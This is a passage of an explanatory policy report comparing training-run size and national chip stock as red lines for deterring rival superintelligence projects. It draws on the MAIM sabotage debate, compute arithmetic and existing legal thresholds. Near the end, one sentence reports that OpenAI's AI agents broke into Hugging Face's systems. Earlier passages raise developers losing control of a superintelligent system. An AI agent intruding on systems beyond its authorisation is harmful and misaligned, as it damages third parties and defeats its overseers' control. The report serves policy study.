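# Training-run size or total national chip stock as the trigger for deterrence against rival AI projects

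## The two measures and what a deterrent threat requires of them

Deterrence against rival AI projects is the idea that one state can keep another from building superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people in every strategically important field) by threatening to disable the project or punish its owner in some other way. Such a threat needs a trigger, or red line, which is an act or condition that the threatening state can observe and will respond to. Two numerical candidates are the amount of computation used to train a single AI model and the number of AI chips a state controls.

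Both measures use computing power, mostly for practical reasons. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to take back. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that chips, by contrast, are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain. Advanced training typically needs tens of thousands of them in large, power-hungry buildings, which are harder to hide than a file of code.

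### Chips, runs and FLOP

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. Developers use large fleets of them for research, training, and running finished models for customers, according to *AI Chip Users* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the AI industry's computing power and how it is used. Many accelerators can do any of these jobs, so chips used to answer chatbot queries today may be used to train a model next month.

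During training, software feeds a model vast amounts of data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A training run is one continuous period of training that starts either from scratch or from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights. The size of a run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) spent on it. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as one addition or one multiplication. FLOP is an amount of work, while a chip's speed is in FLOP per second. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

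A cluster is a group of accelerators networked closely enough to work on one task, usually at one site because data takes longer to travel between distant chips. A state's national compute stock is all the accelerators it controls or could commandeer, including privately owned ones.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a stock of them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) by the H100's rate, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on specification sheets, and real performance can differ. The world had over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits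 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

### From chips to days

One formula ties the two measures together. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* uses it to work out the size of a run from the hardware behind it:

run size (FLOP) = chips × peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) × utilisation × time (seconds)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a typical figure of around 30 to 50% for large runs.

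Take a state that holds 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, of which 200,000 form its largest cluster. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. At 40% utilisation the cluster delivers 200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A run of 10^27 FLOP then takes 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. If the state could put its whole stock on the same run, it would finish in about 29 days. (Whether it could is a separate matter, since there are practical limits on making scattered chips work as one.)

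| | Largest cluster | Whole stock |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Speed at 40% utilisation, FLOP per second | 8 × 10^19 | 4 × 10^20 |
| Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP | about 14 days | about 3 days |
| Time for a run of 10^27 FLOP | about 145 days | about 29 days |

The 145-day figure depends on the assumed utilisation and number format. The cluster needs 193 days at 30% utilisation and 116 at 50%. Number format matters even more, because halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. Epoch AI believes that major labs now widely train with 8-bit formats. If utilisation stayed the same, the switch would halve every time in the table. An observer who had counted every chip in the cluster correctly could therefore still place the end of the run anywhere between about 58 and 193 days after its start.

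A cap on the chip stock limits how fast a state can train, but a state that trains for long enough can still use a large total amount of compute. By the same formula, 100,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the example stock, would complete 10^27 FLOP in about 289 days. A cap on run size lets a state keep buying chips, and each purchase shortens the time it would need to exceed the cap later.

Breakout time is the name for that interval: the time from a decision to cross a forbidden line to the completion of the crossing. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use the term in two slightly different ways. In one place it is the time an actor would need for a prohibited AI activity, and in another the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond permitted capabilities. For a training run it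 helps to split it:

breakout time = preparation time + running time

Preparation covers everything between the decision and the start of the run, such as gathering chips and connecting them. The formula gives the running time. In the example, a ready cluster needs almost no preparation, so its breakout time is about 145 days. The breakout time for the whole stock is 29 days plus the time the state takes to assemble it. Assembling the whole stock therefore saves time only if it takes less than about 116 days.

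For a standoff to be stable, Barnett and Scher say, states must be able to detect dangerous development and respond to it in less than any one country's breakout time. Detection, argument over the evidence, a political decision and the response itself must all fit within that time. They suggest that states could lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip plants. They also warn that it may be very short, even with little computing power, once AI systems can automate AI research.

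*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long restraint on AI remains enforceable, finds that growth in computing power shortens the time in which other states can still respond to a violation. In the example, doubling the chip stock would cut the 29 days to fewer than 15, but it would not help a cabinet decide any faster.

### Denial, punishment and the seven conditions

Deterrence means dissuading someone from an act by attaching a consequence they want to avoid. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which draws on the political scientist Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, distinguishes two forms. Deterrence by denial makes the rival think the act is more likely to fail. The textbook case is arming an ally so that it can resist invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty beyond the act itself, such as economic sanctions, that would leave the rival worse off even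 if it succeeded.

In AI deterrence, denial means threatening to disrupt the rival's project, and punishment means threatening something else the rival values. Strategists often regard denial as more stable and less escalatory when it is credible, but MIRI doubts that states could threaten enough disruption to AI projects, because sabotage would probably delay a project rather than stop it. Breakout time matters more for denial, because a threat of denial is credible only if the response can arrive before the run ends. Punishment can in principle come later, but a state that fears superintelligence is unlikely to want to rely on punishing a rival that already has it.

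MIRI drew up a checklist of seven conditions in April 2025, in answer to a proposal that the United States and China deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. In slightly plainer words than the original, they are:

1. The rival cannot do the unwanted act without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the deterring state is able to carry out the threat.
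5. The rival believes that it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival could gain, on balance, from the act.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits at all.

MIRI illustrates the framework with Taiwan. The unwanted act is a large-scale Chinese attack, the implicit red line is the start of that attack, and the threat combines possible American military intervention with severe economic consequences. The red line and the unwanted act are nearly the same in this case, because China would cross the line as soon as it began the attack, and an invasion is hard to miss.

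Neither AI trigger directly measures the unwanted act, which is building a system powerful enough to upset the balance of power. A count of FLOP or of chips is only a stand-in for it. The choice between them depends mainly on three conditions about the line itself: the act must require crossing it, others must be able to monitor it, and a government must be able to say plainly where it is. The other four conditions concern the threat and the state that receives it, although a badly chosen line can make those harder to meet too.

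### The two threats

With a run-size trigger, a state threatens its rival, "If any one of your training runs exceeds 10^27 FLOP, we will act against it." With a stock trigger, the threat is, "If the accelerators you control exceed 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, we will act to bring the number down." The figures are placeholders chosen to match the example state.

No government appears to have declared either threat, and a search of news from September and early October 2026 found none. In April 2025, MIRI asked why there were no threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Think tanks have gone further. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) was published on 27 August by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the report's author, the former official Jacob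 Stokes, wants Washington to prepare for China reaching artificial general intelligence (AI at or above human level across most tasks) first. His options range from cyberattack to missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous. In that account, the trigger for action is a capability, with no threshold in FLOP or chips. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, from the Chinese state newspaper, replied that such ideas could later become official policy, which implies that they are not policy yet.

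Both threats have trouble with the first condition about the line, that a rival cannot build the feared system without crossing it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms, better hardware and progress in distributed training will at some point make big data centres unnecessary for advancing the frontier. MIRI adds that a model's capabilities can grow considerably after training, through further adjustment and through software that lets it act on its own. Barnett and Scher note that other states might get very little warning if a modest amount of extra training on an existing model were enough to produce the feared system. These points count most directly against a limit on the size of a run, but they also count against a limit on chips, because a project that needs fewer FLOP also needs fewer chips, or less time on the ones it has. Both limits would need to be lowered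 regularly.

The checklist has no separate entry for the opposite error, in which a state crosses the line without doing anything its rivals fear. For example, a million accelerators may be serving office software. A threat to attack them anyway is hard to believe, so an overly broad trigger weakens the fifth condition, the one about will.

Interviews with AI researchers suggest that this looseness comes with any measurable line. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger that motivated it. An abstract line such as "autonomous self-improvement" matches the danger more closely, but nobody has a good way to measure it. Another participant called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which fairly describes a numerical limit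 in a treaty. Participants disagreed on whether red lines are worth having at all.

A national chip stock is easier to monitor than the size of a training run. Sastry and colleagues distinguish between measuring hardware and measuring the computation that went into a model. Inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications, but an outsider has to infer the size of a run, usually from the cluster and the running time, and those inferences can be very imprecise. Epoch AI attaches a 90% confidence range to its estimates of training runs, and for the most speculative ones, including GPT-4, the range is a factor of about 31 in either direction. An estimate of 10^27 FLOP with that range would be compatible with anything from about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^28. Most of Epoch's ranges for chip sales are a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

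That comparison makes the stock trigger look somewhat better than it is. The sales figures are based on company accounts and press reports, and they cover chips sold by each designer, not chips held by each state. A government that wanted to hide accelerators would keep them out of such records. Intelligence services also presumably know more about foreign training runs than Epoch AI does. Still, the two measurements are useful together. As Sastry and colleagues note, a cluster's specifications show whether it could train a system of a given size, so a state that can see the hardware can at least rule out some runs.

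A run-size trigger also has a timing problem. A 10^27 FLOP run crosses a 10^27 FLOP threshold only on its last day, so a government that waits for the crossing responds to a finished model, which anyone can copy. It could set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP instead. That would leave about 130 days between the crossing and the end of a 10^27 FLOP run on the example cluster, or 26 days if the run used the whole stock. A stock trigger comes earlier, since a state crosses it by acquiring chips, before any forbidden run begins.

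A threshold on either measure looks easy to announce, but two governments could misunderstand each other if their counting rules differ. Some software counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while Epoch AI counts it as two, which doubles the total. A second run that starts from a finished model might inherit that model's FLOP or start again from zero. For the chip stock, the governments would have to agree on which number format to use when converting to H100-equivalents, and on whether to count chips still in their crates.

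### Four tests

Four tests allow the triggers to be compared across laws, technologies and historical precedents. Observability is whether the deterring state can detect a crossing by means it actually has, early enough to respond, which adds a deadline to the monitoring condition. Gaming is whether a rival can get the system it wants without formally crossing the threshold, for instance by splitting one large run into several smaller ones or renting accelerators abroad that nobody adds to its stock.

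The escalation test concerns what happens when someone acts on the trigger, rightly or wrongly. False alarms are more likely if ordinary commerce can cross the line, and a response against a country's entire chip stock would harm far more of its economy than a response against one training run. The risk of escalation also depends on the means used. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of ballistic attack alone, which it considers dangerously unstable.

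Conversion is the movement of accelerators from other work, or from storage, into one training run. The test is how much of its stock a state can convert, and how quickly. The example state triggers neither threat as worded above, because it holds exactly the permitted million H100-equivalents and need not be training anything. If it could convert the whole stock in a week, it would be 36 days from finishing a run of 10^27 FLOP. If conversion took six months, it would finish sooner on the cluster it already has, and its rivals would have the full 145 days before the run ended.

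## The 2025 proposal to deter superintelligence by threatening sabotage

MIRI wrote its checklist in response to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that March in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, a state that seeks sole control of the most advanced AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

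The argument starts from the premise that great powers will probably fear a rival's superintelligence project. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop and field new weapons faster than others could counter them, and it might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. Other states would have little reason to trust its promises of restraint. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025), a defence of MAIM, gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise of peaceful use. The builders might also lose control of the system, which would endanger their allies as much as their enemies. A government that believes this has a reason to disable a rival's project even if it doesn't know about MAIM.

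MAIM is therefore partly a forecast and partly advice. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper does not separate the two. The advice is mostly about making a standoff less likely to end in war, for example by having governments discuss their red lines and work out ways to verify each other's claims.

The response follows an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. All the steps before the last are forms of denial, and the last is punishment. According to MIRI, escalating slowly gives the rival several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out how well a mild measure works before trying a harsher one.

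### A red line around an activity

Under mutual assured destruction, the trigger for retaliation is a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else. MAIM has no such clear trigger because it calls for action before the feared system exists, so a state has to judge when a rival's project has become too dangerous to leave alone.

Hendrycks's example of a project that crosses the line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development without human researchers. In a post on X that MIRI quotes, he describes thousands of AIs doing this work. He expects a recursion to take months and thinks other states could notice and disrupt it in that time. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists critical capabilities, including autonomous AI research, sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology.

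None of this sets a threshold, either in FLOP for a training run or in accelerators for a country. Hendrycks and colleagues' remarks on hardware weigh against such thresholds, because they want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that merely runs consumer services. Two data centres with 100,000 accelerators each would then deserve different treatment depending on what the chips were doing, but a trigger based on national chip stock would count them the same.

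Training-run size tracks what a project is doing more closely than total chip stock does, but a trigger based on it can miss the recursion, in which AI models do the research that improves AI. Those models have already been trained. The computing power goes into running thousands of copies of them and their experiments, and for some time none of those experiments has to be a record-breaking training run. The total number of chips does at least limit how many copies can work at once.

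In another part of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to enriched uranium. They want to keep advanced chips away from rogue actors, such as terrorists who might use AI to help them make a virus or break into critical systems. A superpower could meet that standard while owning ten million accelerators, provided it knew where they all were. Still, a reliable register of chips is most of what a trigger based on national chip stock would need, so a register built to keep chips from rogue actors could later be used for deterrence.

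### Abecassis's objections

David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI critique, thinks a line at automated research is about as late as a line could be. It would permit AI systems to write software on their own but forbid the same systems from producing something like a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. He doubts that any state could monitor a rival closely enough, and react fast enough, to intervene between those two points.

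There is also no clear moment at which research becomes automated. AI systems speed up their developers' work a little more with each generation, and a state can advance by steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic that strategists call salami slicing. If human researchers still approved one experiment in fifty, the state could argue that its research was not fully automated, and a rival government would have to decide whether to go to war over so small a difference.

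Abecassis considers moving the line back to the point where a model becomes capable of such research, but finds that this creates new problems. Capabilities tend to advance together, so a developer who only wants a model to be better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research. The line would therefore rule out much of the ordinary progress that the proposal is meant to allow. Developers also cannot predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software vulnerabilities, and a foreign government relying on stolen fragments of what they believe would be even less able to predict it.

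Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, so they need not rely on spying alone. Abecassis's sharpest objection, in his MIRI essay, is that this is circular, because the threat requires a line that the threatening state can monitor, but the state can monitor that line only after the threat has won it inspections. The way out he sees is to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI until the rival allows inspections. He says this appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

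Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Earlier lines would be easier to monitor and enforce, but he accepts that they would also stop advanced AI from being developed at all, and so delay some of its benefits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made a somewhat similar proposal in a 2023 article for *TIME*. He called for an international moratorium on frontier AI and said that participating countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

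Neither of his candidates is quite a stock trigger. A limit on fabrication restricts the flow of new chips, but not the million that a state already holds or those it can import. A limit on concentration restricts clusters, so a state could stay within it by keeping its million accelerators in a hundred small sites, although it would have to gather the chips or find a way to train across the sites before it could do a very large run. A national total would include both imported chips and those in scattered sites, but it would also include every chip that does harmless work.

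### How exact a red line has to be

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would leave plenty of time. They say most projections put months to years between fully automated research and superintelligence, whereas Abecassis worries about days or weeks. If they are wrong, they add, the transparency measures that MAIM recommends, such as verifying the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres, could support earlier lines with a wider margin.

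The fallback is a large concession because it allows for the failure of the example red line, whose replacement would probably look much like the hardware limits Abecassis asked for. It also needs an answer to the charge of circularity, and the one available is espionage. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and grow into shared verification. They describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax, and frontier data centres as too large and too hot to put underground easily. That is a reasonable place to start, but espionage is a more dependable way to monitor data centres than research, because a lab can hide its research by improving computer security more easily than it can hide a data centre by shrinking it. MAIM therefore advises states against hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, which is a lot to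 ask of a government that also fears theft.

They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no one has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Courts work with words like "reasonable", and they say tax law is unusually fragile because it avoids such words. They agree, however, that "AGI" would be too empty a threshold to shape a rival's expectations. Governments could clarify a loose line through continuing talks, and if talks failed, the rival would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

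The tax comparison shows a real problem with numerical triggers. If the limit is 10^27 FLOP, a rival can plan a run of 9.9 × 10^26, just as a company can arrange its accounts to stay below a threshold. A vague limit gives the rival no number to stay under. The power-grid example is less persuasive because it involves only one kind of uncertainty. Nobody knows exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response, but everybody would know that the power had gone out. With automated research, the deterring state may be unsure both where its own limit is and how close the rival has come to it. A vague limit is less of a problem when the rival's activity is easy to observe, and chips and buildings are easier to observe than research.

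An exact trigger would not end salami slicing either. A state that went from 1,000,000 to 1,010,000 H100-equivalents would indisputably have crossed the example stock trigger, but hardly anyone would believe that its rival would attack over 10,000 chips. If the rival let that small crossing pass, it would in effect have raised the trigger.

### What a rival can see

Wildeford and Delaney write that large data centres make AI development visible today, but that hidden sites or better distributed computing could change that. Even if a rival can see a project, it might misjudge how dangerous the resulting system is. They add that the world regards training AI as legitimate business and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. For MAIM to hold, governments would have to start treating a frontier training run or a large new data centre as something close to an act of war. That objection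 applies fully to any trigger based on hardware, but less to one based on handing AI research over to machines, which fewer people would consider ordinary business.

A reader defending MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that states might agree to disclose how much computing power they have, where it is and what they are using it for. A trigger based on total chip stock depends on the amount, while one based on training-run size depends on the use, which is the hardest of the three for outsiders to check.

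In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold explains how a count of chips could mislead. In his example, the United States sees China stockpiling high-end chips and concludes that China is pulling ahead, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. The United States sets its sabotage plans in motion, and China retaliates. Intelligence services could also make the opposite mistake, watching the chips and missing a new model architecture. As evidence, Arnold cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose low cost and modest hardware surprised American officials in January 2025. He wants states to track algorithms, architectures, data efficiency, talent and energy as well as hardware.

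He also worries about how uncertainty affects frightened governments. If each side believes the other will attack once it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to strike first. Spying may make this worse, because a rival cannot easily tell an agent checking for dangerous research from one stealing it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it does not help in choosing a trigger. In Arnold's hypothetical scenario, Washington goes wrong because it has decided in advance that a large chip stockpile warrants sabotage. If the trigger were tied to automated research, the same stockpile would be a reason to investigate further. Washington would then risk acting too late, since investigating takes time and may find nothing until the research is well under way.

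The first detailed response to MAIM was *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. In it, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. They also argued, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that even a credible threat might not deter a state, because it would lose about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either.

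The defence of the proposal is that threats can still change how a rival proceeds. The rival may choose less risky methods, or spend money on protection instead of research. The RAND objection is also strongest where complying means giving up the whole programme. Under a chip-stock trigger, a state that complies keeps its million accelerators, and under a training-run trigger it keeps all the runs below the limit. It loses much less by stopping at the limit than by having its data centres disabled, at least if it does not think that superintelligence lies just beyond.

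Two of the RAND critics have since worked on approaches that don't rely on the threat of sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to ride out the transition, without disrupting its own technological progress. A state that could survive a rival building superintelligence first would have less need for a red line, though MAIM's defenders would presumably reply that nobody knows how to survive that.

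### Four places to draw the line

The lines in this dispute fall at different stages of one process, in which a state buys chips, builds them into a cluster, trains a large model, and sets copies of that model to work on AI research. The example state from the previous section shows roughly how much time remains before superintelligence at each stage. The example assumes that a run of 10^27 FLOP, which takes 145 days on the state's cluster of 200,000 H100-equivalents, produces a model able to automate AI research, and that this research starts the day the run ends. The table compares a recursion that reaches superintelligence in two weeks, in line with Abecassis's fear, with one that takes a year, which fits the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja.

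| Trigger | What a rival learns | Time left if recursion takes two weeks | Time left if recursion takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchase | The state will have more computing power, for any purpose | 159 days, plus delivery and construction | 510 days, plus delivery and construction |
| Start of cluster construction | It will be able to do a large run, or serve many customers | 159 days, plus the rest of construction | 510 days, plus the rest of construction |
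| Run passes 10^26 FLOP | It is training a large model, of unknown ability | 144 days | 495 days |
| Automated research begins | It is doing what the rival fears | 14 days | 365 days |

Each later trigger in the table leaves fewer innocent explanations. Chips or a finished cluster can serve a cloud business, but a large run means that somebody is making a new model. Once that model is conducting research without people, little room for misunderstanding remains. Later triggers also leave less time to respond, and how serious that loss is depends almost entirely on the speed of the recursion. If a recursion takes a year, even the latest trigger leaves more time than the whole training run took. If it takes two weeks, waiting for automated research instead of acting on the run gives up 130 of the 144 days.

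The last row overstates how long a rival would have to respond, because its figures count from the day the research begins and a rival will not learn of it that day. Deliveries and construction sites are visible from outside, but the change from training a model to letting it do research happens in software and leaves the building looking the same. An intelligence service that needed a month to confirm the change would have eleven months left in the slow case. In the fast case, the superintelligence would have been finished two weeks before the service confirmed the change.

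## Legal thresholds for a single training run

Governments already impose legal duties on AI developers based on the size of a training run. Depending on the law, a developer whose run is large enough may have to report to officials, publish safety documents, evaluate the model's capabilities or monitor incidents. To write these rules, governments had to choose a threshold and decide which computation counts towards it. Rival states that wanted a red line on run size would have to do the same.

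President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 was the first to set such a threshold. It required companies to report ongoing and planned training of any powerful general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Both figures were provisional until the Secretary of Commerce set others. The section on reporting had no rule for adding up separate stages of training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

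The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets a lower threshold and counts compute broadly. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, the Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it does once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The total includes all compute the developer uses to improve the model before deployment, such as for pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of general data), fine-tuning (shorter training on selected examples) and generating synthetic data (training material written by a model). The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold as technology changes.

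California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, returned to a threshold of 10^26. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the good attempts) or other material modification, according to the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold and counting rule. An earlier version also required the computing to have cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

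Biden's order also required anyone who acquired or built a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power, whatever its intended use. The rule applied to machines in a single data centre, networked at more than 100 gigabits per second, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The order did not specify a number format, so the threshold could mean about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak or 50,000 at 8-bit. At 40% utilisation, the 100,000 H100s would take 29 days to complete 10^26 FLOP, the order's threshold for reporting a model.

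Outsiders can monitor this threshold more easily than the one for models, but it did not limit a national chip stock. Ten data centres with 40,000 H100s each would all have fallen below it.

### Why the rules work at home

A developer knows the size of its own training run because its engineers plan the run in advance and their software logs the work as it proceeds. Pistillo and colleagues list among the advantages of a compute threshold that developers can estimate the figure before training and others can verify it afterwards. The California and New York laws cover a company that has started training and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold, so the duties can begin before the run reaches the threshold.

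New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a company's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including for false statements about catastrophic risk. These penalties are small for a company with revenues in the billions. The harm from catching a harmless model is also small, since its developer faces only some extra reporting and safety work. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using a compute threshold as a filter that prompts further scrutiny. A government that used the same threshold to decide on sabotage would be relying on it much more heavily.

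Some features of these laws would not work in a red line. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and a military laboratory may have no revenue. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. That exemption is harmless in a transparency law, but in a red line it would let a rival state avoid the trigger by moving its most dangerous project onto a campus.

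The laws may not require developers to report a training run's total FLOP, the number a foreign government would want. New York's disclosure statement must name the developer, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts, and the report that accompanies a new model covers matters such as the model's release date, intended uses and risks. Neither list includes a FLOP total, though the regulator can ask for more in the disclosure statement. California's legislators did notice that checking from outside is difficult. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes "external verifiability" among the factors to weigh in deciding whom the law should cover.

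Biden's order told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report a foreign customer's large training run and the customer's identity. That could work because an American company owned the computers, but the US government could not require a report from a Chinese company that trains on its own chips in China.

### Estimating someone else's run

A government watching a foreign project has to estimate a run's compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time. It also has to determine separately how many of the chips at a site are being used for the same run.

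One way to estimate the largest training run a company could do is from its power capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* uses OpenAI's reported capacity, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, to estimate that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for about 200 runs of 10^26 FLOP. This is an upper limit on any single run, but it is too high to show whether OpenAI had crossed a threshold of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. The estimate also relies on figures that OpenAI reported, and a secret project would not report any.

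A busy data centre is weak evidence of a record-breaking training run, because developers use even their research chips mostly for work other than training their next product. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The figures for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12% and 23%. The rest went on things like experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of money, and the shares of FLOP may differ because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

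Suppose an intelligence service watches the example state's cluster of 200,000 H100-equivalents run for 60 days, and it knows the correct chip count and the dates. The table gives three possible explanations of what it saw.

| What the chips were doing | Size of the largest run after 60 days |
|---|---|
| All on one run, 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP |
| All on one run, 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
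| Half on one run, 16-bit numbers, 15% utilisation | 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

The run exceeds the example trigger of 10^27 if the first explanation is right, but falls below even California's threshold if the third is. A utilisation of 15% is low but not absurd, since Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pretraining in their study of the Chinese companies, and less for reinforcement learning. An agent with access to the training logs could settle the question, but a government that acted on the agent's report would have to expose its source or ask the world to trust it.

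Little is publicly known about how much computing power was used to train the newest models. None of the ten latest entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, all from autumn 2026, estimates this for a particular model. They do give a score for OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which has 166 on an index of capabilities. Researchers can measure capabilities by setting a model problems once they have access to it. Epoch AI's database of models may hold rough figures for the computing power behind some of 2026's closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, but companies rarely disclose how they divide up their computing power. Outsiders can therefore find out what a new model can do more easily than how much computation went into it, but they can test it only after the training run has ended.

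### A total that exists only at the end

Even with an exact daily count of the computation used so far, an intelligence service wouldn't know how large a training run will be, because that depends on when the developer stops it. The developer may end the run early if the model stops improving, or extend it if it is going well.

If the limit is 10^27 FLOP and a state needs 30 days to respond, it has to decide on day 115 of the example cluster's 145-day run, when the total is about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. A run that the developer plans to end the next morning, within the limit, looks the same at that point. California deals with this by considering what the developer intends, but a foreign government has to guess. Although it has threatened to act if a run exceeds 10^27 FLOP, in practice it would act because it expects a run to exceed that limit, and the accused state could truthfully reply that it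 had not done so.

A lower limit, such as 10^26, makes the forecast harder. On day 15 of the example run, the deterring state would have to decide whether the run would grow five or ten times larger. Many runs that cross the lower limit will never come near the higher one.

Plans can also change for reasons unrelated to foreign threats. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI did not restart its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

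A foreign government could learn all this from the news because OpenAI chose to disclose it. An unannounced pause is easy to miss, since the chips may move to other work. An observer who mistook a two-week pause on the example cluster for two weeks of training would overstate the run by almost California's entire threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Announcements would also be less reliable under a deterrence regime, because a state that expected sabotage would have a motive to announce a pause even if it were still training.

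### Splitting a run into stages

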